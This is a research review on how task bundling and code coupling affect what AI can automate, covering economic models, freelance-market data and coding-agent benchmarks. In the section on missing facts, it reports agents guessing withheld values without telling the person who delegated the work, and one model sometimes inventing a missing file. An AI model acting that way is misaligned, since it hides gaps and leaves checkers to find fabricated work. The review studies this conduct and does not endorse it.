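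Demirer and colleagues describe all these results as associations. Neighbouring tasks often resemble each other, and someone who has an AI tool open for one task may use it for the next, whether or not this saves a check. In the business processes, two adjacent steps with similar wording may also have received their labels from the same O\*NET task, which would automatically produce a run.

The records also don't show whether a person checked the work between adjacent AI tasks, which is the part of the model that matters most for verification. The researchers therefore counted any two adjacent tasks done by AI as a chain. A worker who asked Claude for an analysis, corrected it, and then asked for a report would look the same as one who read only the report. The data fit the prediction that AI use clusters, but they don't show that people are skipping the checks in between.

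### Order, coupling and old hand-offs

The fragmentation index measures which steps are adjacent, whereas modularity is about which steps depend on each other. For example, when a company moves office, somebody may update the address on the website and then order new business cards. These steps are adjacent on the checklist, but neither depends on the other. The number of desks the company chose two months earlier affects where the electrician puts the sockets, but the index would not count this link because the steps are far apart.

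Adjacent steps are often coupled, meaning that one depends on the output of the one before. A data scientist's report, for example, depends heavily on the analysis. To the extent that this is typical, Demirer and colleagues' model implies that coupled steps should go to AI together, as one block with one output. Such a block would be a module if it had few outside links. But Demirer and colleagues did not measure dependencies, so their results can't show whether low coupling predicts AI use. Their model also gives a reason to expect less benefit from dividing work finely, because each extra part that someone checks separately adds work.

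The closest thing to coupling in the model is the cost of a hand-off between workers, since the recipient has to learn what has been done and why. Demirer and colleagues argue that this cost is low at a natural break, such as a finished design or a signed-off specification, and much higher partway through a task. They use this to explain why professors wipe their own boards. A university could pay someone less to do it, but finding that person in the middle of a lecture would cost more than it saved.

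They illustrate the effect on jobs with three tasks, where a worker's wage rises with the total skill the job requires. If hand-offs cost nothing, the cheapest arrangement is three specialists, at a cost of 9. If the hand-off after the first task takes 3 units of time and the one after the second takes only 0.5, three specialists cost 18.5. The firm can reduce this to 18 by giving the first two tasks to one worker and the third to another. This divides the work at the quicker hand-off, much as the firms in Colfer and Baldwin's review tended to outsource the more modular components.

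An AI chain can cross a boundary of this kind. In another of Demirer and colleagues' examples, an expert does a short, difficult step and hands over to a less skilled worker, who does a long, easy one. When AI is unreliable, both work by hand. When AI becomes good enough at the easy step, it helps the second worker. Once its chance of completing a standard task exceeds about 77%, the cheapest arrangement is for the less skilled worker to have AI do both steps and check only the final output, which eliminates the hand-off and the expert's job.

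The old boundary existed because experts are expensive, and that reason no longer applies once AI does the expert's step. If this is common, then as AI improves, an organisation's existing division of labour will become a worse guide to what AI takes over. But the example assumes that someone who can't do the difficult step can still judge a result that depends on it. That may be true of a program that either runs or doesn't, but it is much less likely for a medical diagnosis or a legal argument.

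### Why some tasks are hard to separate

A firm may keep a task with a person even when AI can do it, because separating it from the rest of the job is costly. *Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle* (Garicano, Li and Wu, 2026) models this using a job with two tasks. AI can either help the worker with one task or do it autonomously while the worker does the other. In a weak bundle, the firm can separate the tasks cheaply, so AI takes over one and the human job gets narrower. In a strong bundle, the firm can't reassign either task separately, so AI makes the worker better at the job but doesn't replace them in either task. AI may therefore change two occupations in very different ways even if it can do the same share of the tasks in each.

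Radiology is Garicano's main example. In 2016, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton warned that AI would displace radiologists, but radiology is now among the best-paid medical specialties and is hiring at record levels. According to *Luis Garicano on AI and Messy Jobs* (2026), a talk summary from Markus' Academy, Garicano attributes this to radiologists also talking to patients, consulting surgeons and deciding hard cases. He lists three things that can keep such tasks together in one job: the need to synchronise actions, knowledge that carries over from one task to another, and outcomes that people can measure only jointly.

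Even if its tasks need little communication, a job can be hard to divide between AI and a person when their work is measured jointly, because each part is hard to check separately. For example, if AI reads a scan, a doctor discusses it with the surgeon, and the patient then gets the wrong treatment, the hospital may not be able to tell whether the AI or the doctor made the mistake. It may then prefer to make one person responsible for both tasks.

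The radiology example suggests that bundling protected the job, but it can't establish this. Demand for scans may have grown, and hospitals may legally need a doctor's signature on each report. Calling a bundle strong only after it has survived also risks circular reasoning. Garicano says that good research on which bundles will survive is lacking, so managers can't yet measure bundle strength in advance and use it as a forecast.

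Philip Trammell's *Workflows and Automation* (2026) is about the second item on Garicano's list, knowledge that carries over. In a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The import of cross-task productivity* (2026), Trammell gives the example of a programmer who spends half the day writing code and half debugging it. If AI writes all the code, the programmer saves half the day only if debugging takes no longer than before. But people debug their own code faster because they know what they meant it to do. If the programmer is half as productive at debugging code that somebody else wrote, four hours of debugging become eight, and AI saves no time.

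This latent dependency is unusual because the code is a complete, written output, and nothing else has to pass from the coding step to the debugging step. Beyond the code itself, the two steps are linked only by what the programmer learned from writing it, so a map of the company's files and approvals would miss the connection.

Trammell shows that, with such spillovers, automating the first few tasks in a closely linked group adds little or nothing to output, because workers keep doing some of those tasks themselves to stay good at the others. Automating the rest adds much more, since nobody then needs the practice. Demirer and colleagues similarly conclude that AI is most useful when it can do a whole run of steps, but they attribute the gain to fewer checks, while Trammell attributes it to no longer needing a person who understands the earlier work. Unlike Trammell, Demirer and colleagues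 assume that somebody can check the end of a chain just as quickly without having done the earlier steps. The debugging example suggests that this is often false.

In *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation*, Gans (2026) treats the loss of context between workers as the main drawback of dividing a job. Adding easy tasks to an expert's job wastes expensive time, but splitting the tasks forces each recipient to reconstruct earlier work. Firms draw job boundaries where these losses balance. In his model, automating a task with a machine that has standardised interfaces splits the job. If operating the machine requires the worker's own context, the job can become wider instead.

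Of these models, Gans's gives the most direct theoretical support to the idea that interfaces affect what people can hand over. It also implies that the boundaries between jobs will move. AI that only reduces the loss of context, for instance by summarising a case for the next person, can change how tasks are grouped into jobs without automating any of them. In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, Gans describes what a hospital might do once AI reads images. It could create one broad role in which a doctor consults with physicians and oversees the AI model, or it could split these duties between a senior clinician and a governance specialist. The tasks left over from the old job don't determine which the hospital will choose.

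Some evidence suggests that clients are combining tasks in new ways. *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (Chin, Kala and colleagues, 2026) compares ordinary job postings on Upwork, a freelancing platform, with AI-related ones, in which clients ask for AI skills or tools or for someone to improve AI output. The AI-related postings included slightly more tasks on average, 3.35 against 3.19. On average, 8.4% of the task pairs in an AI-related posting were ones that clients had rarely requested together before generative AI, compared with 2.4% in other postings. Nearly all of these pairs combined two tasks that had each been common before.

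This fits the idea that old divisions between tasks can change, but it is a weak test of the models. Clients gave these jobs to freelancers, who may have used AI for some, all or none of the tasks. A client who wants an AI-generated video edited and animated might be asking for a new kind of product, which would create unusual combinations of tasks even if the cost of separating them had stayed the same.

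### Is packaging the work enough?

Freelance work provides a test of the stronger claim that AI can take over a job once someone has separated it from the rest of a business and described it to an outsider. Clients on Upwork have already done both. If that were enough, AI should have affected all types of freelance work to a similar degree.

Clients on Upwork had packaged all 63 types of work that Chin and colleagues studied for outsourcing, so packaging can't explain why some types lost share of postings and others gained it. The study compared each type's share of Upwork postings with its share of ChatGPT conversations. Over two years, postings for content writing, which is very common in ChatGPT, fell at more than twice the rate of postings overall. Postings for video and animation, which is relatively rare in ChatGPT, grew by about a third relative to the marketplace. Of the 63 types,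 43 followed this pattern, losing share where ChatGPT use was relatively high or gaining it where use was low. The other 20 didn't, so direct use of AI is only part of the explanation.

Giving packaged projects to agents is a more direct test. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) uses 240 projects, most of them from freelancers on Upwork, in fields including animation, architecture, game development and data analysis. Each project has a written brief, input files and a professional's finished work. The median project took the professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. The brief and files came from the same professional who did the work, so that they would contain everything necessary, and the researchers asked for any missing material. They excluded projects that required interaction with other people.

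These projects are about as self-contained as real work can be, with a complete brief, the right files and no outside dependencies. Evaluators compared each agent's result with the professional's and decided whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least equally good. In October 2025 the best agent's automation rate, the share of projects that pass, was 2.5%, so in almost every case these conditions were not enough for an agent to meet that standard.

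Thirteen months later, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) reported a rate of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, compared with about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The index consisted of packaged freelance projects throughout, so the sixteenfold rise must have come mainly from more capable agents. A forecast of what AI could take over based on packaging alone would have been far too optimistic in 2025 and still wrong about most of the projects in late 2026.

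The Remote Labor Index (Mazeika et al.) can't show whether packaging work into self-contained projects helps agents, because it excluded projects that depended on conversations with a client and so has no badly packaged work for comparison. Agents might have scored lower on such work, and packaging might matter more now that they are capable enough to benefit from it. A proper test would give the same agents projects of similar difficulty with different numbers of outside dependencies.

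The index also gives little information about how the work inside each package is structured. A product animation may need nothing further from the client, but a change to the camera's path can affect the lighting, timing and soundtrack. A project that is modular for the client can therefore be tightly coupled for whoever makes it. Mazeika and colleagues did not measure this internal coupling, so their results don't show how many of the failures it caused.

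A complete brief also didn't make the results easy to check. Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed scoring lists for each project, but found that work could satisfy the items and still fall below professional standards, especially in design. They decided that AI systems could not yet do the evaluation, and asked trained people to compare the whole result with the professional's version. These evaluators agreed with each other more than 94% of the time, but a client who delegates a new project has no finished example of good work to compare with.

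## Do coding agents fail more often where code is tightly coupled?

Software is a good place to test whether coupling makes work harder to delegate, because researchers can find many of the dependencies in the code and run tests on what an agent produces. Coding agents fail when they lack a fact their change depends on, and in large programs they often miss places that also need to change. But it is harder to show that coupling causes these failures, because changes that reach many modules also tend to be large and difficult in other ways.

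### The facts an edit depends on

Suppose an agent changes an online shop's pricing function to return cents instead of dollars. The new function may work on its own, but the invoice page, the refund script and the tests were all written to use dollars. The edit is correct only if it is compatible with that code, so the agent has to know about it when making the change. A tightly coupled program has more of these dependencies for the agent to know about.

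Mohammadi, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *The Working Set of a Coding Agent*, call what the agent lacks "coherence debt". An agent can have a fact in its context window, because it has read the relevant file or because somebody put the fact in its instructions. It may also remember the fact from training, as models often do with popular software. The coherence debt of an edit is the number of facts that the edit requires and that the agent has from neither source:

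coherence debt = | *C* \ (*R* ∪ *K*) |

Here *C* is the set of facts the edit requires, *R* is what the agent has in context at that moment, and *K* is what the model has memorised. The formula counts the facts in *C* that are in neither *R* nor *K*. If the pricing edit requires five facts, and the agent has two of them in context and the model has memorised a third, the debt is two.

The facts can be function calls, tests, configuration values or rules written in prose, so a matrix of calls would miss some of them.

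On this account, coupling means an agent needs more facts to make an edit, but it causes failure only when the agent can't access those facts. So the same code can be hard for one agent and easy for another that has memorised it.

### What happens when a fact is missing

Mohammadi and colleagues invented four software libraries, each in a different programming language, and asked models to update code from a library's first version to its second. Each job involved three files and 12 requirements. In 154 trials, the models received only a description of the task, with no files or tools, and met none of the requirements. When the prompt also contained the list of changes and the original code, the models met at least 9 of the 12 requirements in 299 of 300 trials, and all 12 in 213.

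This result is unsurprising, because nobody can guess the rules of an invented library, and the researchers treat it as calibration. Their work with a real library, Pydantic, shows more about what models remember. Without seeing any files, models passed the same 53 of 79 tests in 32 of 36 trials. After the researchers renamed everything in the library, which made the memorised names useless, models from seven families passed the same 24 tests in 66 of 70 trials. An experiment on well-known software can therefore underestimate how much an agent has to find out.

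Another experiment measured how many tests failed for each missing fact. The program had eight groups of three files, and the files in each group had to agree on a secret value. Four of the 32 tests depended on each group. When the researchers removed the value from two, four, six or all eight groups, the median trial failed exactly four tests per missing value. In a related test, a fact worked equally well whether it was next to the edit or 128,000 characters away.

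Mohammadi and colleagues conclude that the damage from missing facts adds up rather than cascades. But their test program made this outcome likely, because each group had its own value, and a missing value had no obvious way to affect the other groups' tests. In a program where thirty files rely on one date format, not knowing that format could cause most of the tests to fail.

The agents also responded differently to missing facts. When the researchers withheld all eight values, Claude Opus reported that it was blocked in all eight trials, Claude Fable in six of eight, Claude Sonnet in two and Claude Haiku in one. GPT-5 did not report this in any of its eight trials, nor did GLM-5.2 in any of its six. Agents that carried on guessed the values, and Haiku sometimes made up the missing file. When an agent guesses instead of telling the person who delegated the work what it needs, a checker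 has to find the error.

Processing more text didn't make up for missing facts. Among agent set-ups that passed every test, the highest total of text processed was nearly 13 times the lowest. When the researchers withheld half of the values, every set-up they retested passed only about half of the tests.

### Small tests of coupling itself

These experiments varied which facts the agent had, but not how coupled the work was. Mohammadi and colleagues also ran some small tests that come closer to measuring the effect of coupling, using two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. In some trials, the agent could hand parts of the job to subagents, other agents working under it. The table shows how many trials succeeded.

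| Job | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Migration, with no irrelevant material | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Migration, with irrelevant separate documents | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Migration, with irrelevant code in files the agent had to edit | 1 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Coupled migration, one agent | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Coupled migration, with subagents | 1 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Independent fixes, one agent | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
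| Independent fixes, with subagents | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

Irrelevant material seemed to do harm only when it was in files the agent had to read. Agents could ignore a separate document, but they couldn't avoid unneeded code around the lines they had to change. This suggests that module boundaries help partly because agents can tell what they can safely leave unread.

Dividing the coupled migration among subagents seemed to hurt Codex's performance, while dividing the independent fixes did no harm and let Claude Code finish 30% faster. However, if subagents made no difference, a drop at least as large as Codex's would still occur by chance about one time in eight. The table also uses the same trials for both the irrelevant-code condition and the coupled condition with subagents, so it contains less evidence than it appears to. Mohammadi and colleagues call all these results exploratory.

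The independent fixes were about the same size as the migration, so they also allow a rough comparison between coupled and uncoupled work. The agents succeeded in all 12 trials of the independent fixes and 7 of 18 trials of the coupled migration. This result is consistent with coupling making agents fail more often, but the two jobs required different changes, and two thirds of the coupled trials had irrelevant code in their files.

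### Changes that cross large systems

The benchmark *Lolbench* (Peng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on much larger programs. It contains 100 proposals for new features from 29 open-source systems, including the programming language Python and the cluster manager Kubernetes. The average system has 2.4 million lines of code. The average proposal has about 5,000 words, and the developers who carried it out changed about 5,500 lines in 65 files. The agent receives the proposal and the old code, and has to make the change without breaking anything else.

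The two best agents, both using Claude Opus 5, completed 14% of the tasks, and the median agent of the 28 tested completed 2%. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released stronger models, so today's best agents would probably complete more than 14%.

The same model, Opus 5, does far better on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 reported problems from open-source Python projects. *From Repositories to Training Environments* (2026) lists its score as 96.0%. According to *Exploration Structure in LLM Agents for Multi-File Change Localization* (2026), only 14% of the benchmark's problems require changes to more than one file. An agent can therefore get a very high score without being good at changes that cross modules.

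The gap between 96% and 14% is consistent with agents failing more often on tightly coupled code, but it can't establish this because the tasks also differ in other ways. The median solution is 25 lines long in SWE-bench Verified and 2,774 in LoLBench, and a proposal leaves many more decisions to the agent than a bug report does.

Peng and colleagues' analysis of the failures provides better evidence. They attributed about a third of the failures to missing context from other modules, meaning the agent changed some of the right modules but overlooked others. Agents modified between 37% and 65% of the existing files that the human developers changed. This range may exaggerate the problem, because an agent with a different but valid design would also change different files.

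The researchers then gave three agents a list of files and a description of the interfaces from the developers' solution.

| Agent | Tasks completed from the proposal | With file list and interfaces |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Opus 5 | 14% | 34% |
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | 3% | 25% |
| OpenCode with DeepSeek V4 Flash | 1% | 17% |

The existing code was as coupled as before, so much of the difficulty must have come from not knowing where the change had to go or what its interfaces should be. The idea of coherence debt would predict this. But the extra material also revealed design decisions that the agent would otherwise have had to make, and even with this help the best agent failed at two thirds of the tasks.

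*CrossSWE* (2026) tests agents on changes that involve several repositories, which are separately stored collections of code. Inconsistencies between repositories, such as incompatible interfaces, were the most common cause of failure for all five models, accounting for 44% of GPT's failed runs and 29% of DeepSeek's. Because every task in the benchmark crosses repositories, the results can't show whether agents fail more often on coupled work than on other work.

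### Size, memory, tests and documentation

Task size is the most obvious alternative explanation. In *From Repositories to Training Environments*, an agent rebuilt whole programs from written descriptions. The paper sorts these programs by scope, which combines lines of code with the number of outside libraries. The agent fully succeeded in 23.0% of attempts at the fifth of programs with the smallest scope, and in 13.4% at the fifth with the largest. The paper also uses calls between functions to calculate each program's propagation cost, a measure of coupling, but sorting by scope can't separate the effect of coupling from that of size.

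Agents also fail at some small changes. In *Beyond Resolution Rates* (2026), Mehtiyev and Assunção analysed 9,374 runs by 19 agents on SWE-bench Verified. There were 55 problems that no agent solved, and 12 of them required changing ten or fewer lines in a single file. They compared these 12 with 25 problems that every agent solved and found no detectable difference in solution size.

The best agent found the right file in all 12 cases, but in ten it changed the wrong part of the program or misjudged how far the change should reach. For example, a bug in the plotting library Matplotlib doubled a figure's resolution each time someone saved and reloaded it on certain Macs. The correct fix changes three lines in the code that saves the figure, but the agent edited four files that control how figures appear on screen.

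Dependencies between parts could cause this kind of mistake, although Mehtiyev and Assunção did not measure coupling. Better models also seem to make it less often. Opus 5 scored 96.0%, which means it failed only 20 of the 500 problems, so it must have solved at least 35 of the 55 that all the earlier agents had failed.

The answers may also have been in the models' training data. In his talk *modular & legible software for AI (& human) coders* (2026), Daniel Jackson of MIT cited a study that found 94% of the problems in the original SWE-bench dated from before the model's training cutoff. An agent that remembers a program doesn't have to discover its dependencies, so the effect of coupling would be harder to see.

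This may explain a negative result in Mohammadi and colleagues' study. They can't observe coherence debt directly in real projects, so they used a substitute score, which is the share of files importing or imported by an edited file that the agent had recently read. In 122 runs on SWE-bench Verified, this score distinguished successes from failures no better than chance. The models may have already known the projects, or the score may have been based on the wrong files. In test programs that the researchers deliberately built with dependencies that don't appear in imports, imports identified only 40% of the real dependencies.

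Differences in testing can bias the comparison in either direction. If tangled code has fewer tests, more of an agent's mistakes there will go unnoticed, which makes coupling look less harmful than it is. Jackson reported in a talk that 31% of the SWE-bench solutions in the same study had passed only because the tests were incomplete. But problems with more tests are harder to pass. Solutions to Mehtiyev and Assunção's 12 unsolved problems had to pass 2.4 tests on average, compared with 1.2 for the problems that every agent solved.

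If agents do better on modular programs, the reason may be good documentation, which can supply facts an agent would otherwise have to find in the code. *Characterizing the Failure Modes of LLMs in Resolving Real-World GitHub Issues* (2026), which analyses 900 runs, concludes that supplying missing context and hidden constraints often helps more than using a more intelligent model.

However, documentation helps only if it is correct. Mohammadi and colleagues gave agents a written standard that contradicted working code in the same project. In all 39 trials, the agents followed the standard wherever the two disagreed, even when this made the code worse. In a further test with ten trials per condition, agents given a correct standard always made the better choice, agents with no standard did so 33% of the time by following the existing code, and agents given an outdated standard never did.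 A project with neat but obsolete interface documents could therefore be harder for an agent to work on than one with no interface documents.

### Code quality within a file

In *Code for Machines, Not Just Humans*, Borg, Tornhill and colleagues (2026) tested whether a measure of code quality called CodeHealth predicts how well AI models work. CodeHealth scores a file from 1 to 10 according to how easy it should be for a person to understand, with lower scores for features such as deeply nested logic and overly complex functions. Borg and Tornhill work for CodeScene, which sells the measure.

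The researchers selected 5,000 short Python programs from programming competitions. Half were "healthy", meaning they scored 9 or more. Each model had to refactor the programs, which means improving how the code is written without changing what it does. The researchers then ran each competition's tests to see whether the model had broken the program. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Code only 1,000 of the programs because of the cost.

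| Model or agent | Broke healthy code | Broke unhealthy code | Relative reduction for healthy code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite | 54% | 63% | 15% |
| Gemma | 44% | 59% | 25% |
| GLM | 40% | 50% | 20% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 36% | 47% | 24% |
| Qwen | 19% | 28% | 31% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13% | 16% | 17% (not detectable) |
| Claude Code | 4% | 5% | 27% (not detectable) |

The five smaller models clearly did better on healthy code. The differences for the two Claude set-ups could be chance. Claude Code broke 19 of 499 healthy programs and 26 of 501 unhealthy ones. Its failure rate was lower on healthy code by about the same proportion as the smaller models' rates, but there were too few failures to tell whether the difference was real.

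Claude Code also avoided much of the risk by changing little. It mainly renamed variables and tidied the layout, which in most cases left the CodeHealth score unchanged. *From Cosmetic to Structural* (2026) describes a similar pattern in another agent and reports that structural changes were more likely to break a program. A low failure rate at refactoring therefore doesn't show that an agent can safely reorganise tangled code.

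CodeHealth only weakly predicted whether refactoring would break an individual program. Borg and colleagues combined it with the program's length and a measure of how unpredictable the code was to the model. Given one refactoring that broke its program and one that didn't, this combination would identify the broken one 54% to 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

The bigger limitation for this question is that the programs had no dependencies on each other, and the researchers told Claude Code this. A file can be easy to read and still share assumptions with many others, and a bad edit to a messy file does only local damage if the file has almost no connection to anything else. Borg and colleagues list measures of dependencies between files as a subject for future research.

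Coupling within a file may be easier for agents to handle than coupling between files. *Evaluating LLM-Based 0-to-1 Software Generation in End-to-End CLI Tool Scenarios* (2026) reports that agents building command-line tools from scratch typically put all the code in one to three files, while human developers divide it into more modules. The paper suggests that using few files avoids errors between files and keeps the whole program in view.

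### Can models recognise coupling?

An agent that could recognise coupling would know where to look before making a change. In *Efficient Interns or Senior Engineers*, Saad, Chen and colleagues (2025, revised 2026) tested whether five models could recognise it in code from 210 Java projects. They rewrote some classes (units of code that group data with the functions that use it) to depend directly on another specific class. They then asked the models to identify the tightly coupled pairs and measured accuracy with the F1 score, which ranges from 0 to 1 and falls when a model misses a coupled pair or reports a false one.

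The models did well when asked whether a given pair of classes was tightly coupled. GPT-5 Nano, for example, scored 0.92, but only 0.23 when it had to find the coupled pairs itself. Adding unrelated classes also made the task harder. As their number grew, the largest DeepSeek model's score on the open-ended task fell from 0.59 to 0.27.

Unrelated code lowered the models' scores less when they judged cohesion, which is how closely the elements inside a module belong together. It barely changed their scores on the easier cohesion tasks, although scores also fell when the models had to sort a class's functions into groups without hints. One likely reason is that a model can judge cohesion by looking at one class, while coupling involves pairs of classes, and the number of possible pairs grows quickly with the number of classes.

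Experienced developers also found the hardest coupling task difficult, scoring 0.48 compared with 0.38 for the best model. Saad and colleagues tested only small or older models, and gave them shortened code without the tools an agent would have. An agent can search for every use of a function before changing it, so it may not need to recognise coupling just by reading the code. But searching for a function's name won't find a latent dependency.

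### The same function with a different structure

The best way to isolate the effect of coupling would be to give agents the same tasks on modular and tightly coupled versions of the same program. The closest experiment is in *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* (2026). Trivedi and Schmitt had AI agents either clean up messy code or degrade clean code, producing six pairs of programs that behave the same way but differ in cleanliness. The degraded versions had duplicated logic, dead code and longer functions, and sometimes combined several modules in one file. Three of the original programs were private, so the model could not have memorised them.

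Claude Code, using Claude Sonnet 4.6, attempted each of 33 tasks ten times on a cleaner version of the code and ten times on a messier version, for a total of 660 trials. It passed 91.3% of the tests on the cleaner code and 92.1% on the messier code, practically no difference. But on the cleaner code it processed 7% less text and returned to files it had already edited 34% less often.

Most of the saving came from the 14 tasks that crossed module boundaries. On these, the agent processed 11% less text in the cleaner versions of the code and went back to files it had already edited about half as often. On tasks inside one complicated function or class, the agent processed no less text in the cleaner versions, because the clean-up had often spread the logic over more places. This suggests that clean boundaries help most when a change has to cross them.

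The saving also varied widely between tasks. The cleaner version required less text in 16 of the 27 main tasks and more in the other 11, a split that could easily arise by chance. Trivedi and Schmitt work for SonarSource, which sells the tool they used to measure cleanliness, although their main finding, that cleanliness doesn't affect success, does little to promote the tool. To check whether comments explained the saving, they removed most of the differences in comments from four pairs, and the cleaner code's advantage remained or grew in three of them.

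There are three reasons not to conclude that coupling is harmless. The researchers tried to keep each program's architecture the same in both versions, so they varied how tidy the code was much more than how its modules depended on each other. With a pass rate above 90%, the tasks may also have been too easy to reveal a difference. Finally, the pass rate counts only tests written for each task, so an agent could pass them all while breaking another part of the program, which is the harm we would expect coupling to cause.

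Another study does vary the architecture while keeping the function fixed. According to the newsletter Engineer's Codex, researchers at EURECOM and the University of Basilicata asked agents to build web services with the same interface. Some versions of the task let the agent choose its own design, while others required it to follow a given architecture and use a particular database and a tool for connecting to it. When the best models had to meet all these constraints, their pass rate on the checks was 30 percentage points lower on average.

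This shows that structure can affect success even when the required behaviour stays the same, but it doesn't show that modular structure helps. The prescribed architecture may have been more modular than the one the agents would have chosen, but it certainly added requirements that every part of the code had to agree with. Specifying the database alone lowered performance by 14 to 19 points.

Korson's PhD thesis, completed in 1988, came closer to the ideal design, but with human programmers. Seven professionals and nine students modified programs of about 900 lines, each with a modular and a monolithic version. As Derek Jones explains on his blog, the participants worked on different combinations of version and task, which lets researchers separate the effect of structure from the effects of the task and the person. None of the studies of agents described here has used this design. To test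 coupling properly, a study of agents using it would need programs that the models haven't memorised, the same documentation for both versions, and tests of the whole program after every change.

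## What happens when coupled work is divided among several agents?

When a coding agent divides a large job among parallel subagents, someone has to fit the parts together, which should be harder when the parts depend heavily on each other. In Mohammadi and colleagues' small trials, dividing a tightly coupled migration seemed to do harm, while dividing independent fixes did not. *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (Lyu, Yin and Zhang, 2026) reports a much larger comparison of agents building whole programs with and without subagents.

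### One agent or several

In one set-up, a single agent built the program. In the other, a main agent decided whether to start subagents and what work to give them. The tasks came from two benchmarks. NL2Repo provides a written specification of a Python library. ProgramBench provides a program's documentation and a working copy of the program, which the agent must not take apart but can run to see the correct output for any input it tries. On both benchmarks, the score is the share of hidden tests passed.

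Lyu and colleagues drew 30 tasks at random from each benchmark and ran them in Codex with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. They repeated the ProgramBench tasks with two newer models.

| Benchmark and model | Single agent | With subagents | Gain in points | Cost compared with a single agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NL2Repo, GPT-5.6 Sol | 67.7% | 70.6% | 2.9 | 3.8 times |
| ProgramBench, GPT-5.6 Sol | 76.2% | 77.4% | 1.2 | 3.2 times |
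| ProgramBench, GPT-6 Sol | 69.5% | 71.0% | 1.5 | 3.1 times |
| ProgramBench, GPT-6.1 Sol | 79.5% | 84.2% | 4.7 | 2.6 times |

These gains are small compared with the variation between runs. Two GPT-5.6 Sol runs of the same setup on the same ProgramBench task differed by about 7 points on average. On 10 of the 30 tasks, subagents helped in one repetition and hurt in the other. More than half of the 4.7-point gain with GPT-6.1 Sol came from one task. At the same cost, a single agent did at least as well as a team.

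The results with GPT-5.6 Sol are also weak evidence about dividing coupled work, because the subagents wrote almost none of the code. In one full set of ProgramBench runs, the main agents started 331 subagents, only two of which wrote any part of a finished program. The others mostly tried out the reference program and reported what it did. This exploration is easy to divide because trying one command doesn't depend on trying another.

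### Why subagents helped on hard tasks

On ProgramBench, subagents helped more on hard tasks than on easy ones. Lyu and colleagues propose three reasons: a team checks its work more, each subagent starts with an empty conversation, and a team writes more modular code. They tested the first two by giving a single agent the same advantage, but only observed the third.

Single agents often stopped too early. Lyu and colleagues read 17 single-agent runs by GPT-5.6 Sol, and every one ended right after a check passed, even though many hidden tests still failed. On skeema, a database tool, the agent's own tests never connected to a database. Lyu and colleagues therefore gave a single agent a short instruction to try the reference program's whole public interface before writing any code, and to check every behaviour it had recorded before finishing. The table shows average results on sixteen hard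 tasks.

| Model | Single agent's score | Gain from subagents | Gain from the instruction | Added cost of subagents | Added cost of the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 56.4% | +8.8 | +6.7 | +275% | +50% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 55.5% | +6.0 | +0.8 | +291% | +5% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 73.5% | +2.8 | −1.5 | +176% | −9% |

With GPT-5.6 Sol, the instruction achieved about three quarters of the average gain from subagents at a fraction of the cost. A few tasks account for most of the instruction's average gain, and its median gain was only 1.3 points. On atlas, another database tool, a single agent scored 47% without the instruction and 75% with it, while a team scored 77%. The approach also needs an oracle. NL2Repo has no reference program, so on four of its hard tasks the researchers told a single agent to check every example in the specification instead, and its score fell on all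 four.

Lyu and colleagues tested the effect of an empty conversation on three hard tasks: a tool for viewing changes to files (delta), a program that compresses web style sheets (lightningcss) and a compiler (solar). They kept the agents working long past the point where agents would normally have stopped. After 8 to 12 hours, when a single agent's progress had slowed, they continued from its code in two ways. One session kept the long conversation, while a chain of fresh sessions started with an empty conversation and cleared it every three hours. The fresh sessions gained more during the first hour in all six comparisons (three tasks with two models) but finished clearly ahead in only one.

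In that case (delta with GPT-6.1 Sol), the agent with the long conversation had become stuck on syntax highlighting, which mattered for only one of the 173 tests it was failing. Over the next hour, 52 of its 55 comparisons with the reference program concerned syntax highlighting, and the number of tests it passed did not rise. Two fresh sessions tried many different features and raised the number of passing tests by 19 and 48.

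The evidence for modularity is weaker. On delta with GPT-5.6 Sol, the single agent put all 7,728 lines of its program in one file, while the team used 22 files, none with more than 12% of the code. Delta was also the only one of the three tasks on which teams clearly beat the single agent at equal cost with both models. In the two cases where a single agent divided its own code into modules, the team was behind or only slightly ahead. But on lightningcss with GPT-5.6 Sol, the single agent wrote one file and still did about as well as the team.

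In these long runs, the researchers told the main agent to give each subagent its own module, an instruction that could have helped even without a team. To check this, they gave it to a single agent working on delta and found that the instruction accounted for at most 3.5 points of the team's 13.8-point lead after four hours. They had picked delta because subagents helped most there in the first experiment, so the team's lead is probably larger than usual.

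Lyu and colleagues measure modularity by how finely the code is divided into files, classes and functions, rather than by how few dependencies there are. The original delta, written by people, has 76 files, but 49 of them, containing 83% of the code, form a loop in which each file depends on the others, directly or indirectly. The GPT-6.1 Sol team's version has 27 files and only two small loops. Judged by dependencies, the agents' version may be more modular, even though it has fewer files.

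### Edits that break shared code

Programs sometimes failed tests they had passed earlier. The most common cause Lyu and colleagues identified was what they call a coupling break. In a coupling break, an agent edits code that every input passes through, usually to add an error check, and the edited code then rejects valid inputs for other features.

In team runs, 15 of the 22 breaks with a known cause were coupling breaks, compared with 15 of 27 in single-agent runs, so agents often make this mistake even when they work alone. Only 6 of the team runs' 15 coupling breaks came from editing or calling a subagent's code, so dividing up the coding doesn't explain most of them.

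Teams broke their programs more often than single agents did. With GPT-6.1 Sol, a team's program temporarily stopped passing some tests about 0.33 times an hour, compared with 0.05 for a single agent, although a team also does more work in an hour. Two of the 30 long team runs ended with a program that would not build, compared with none of the 38 single-agent runs.

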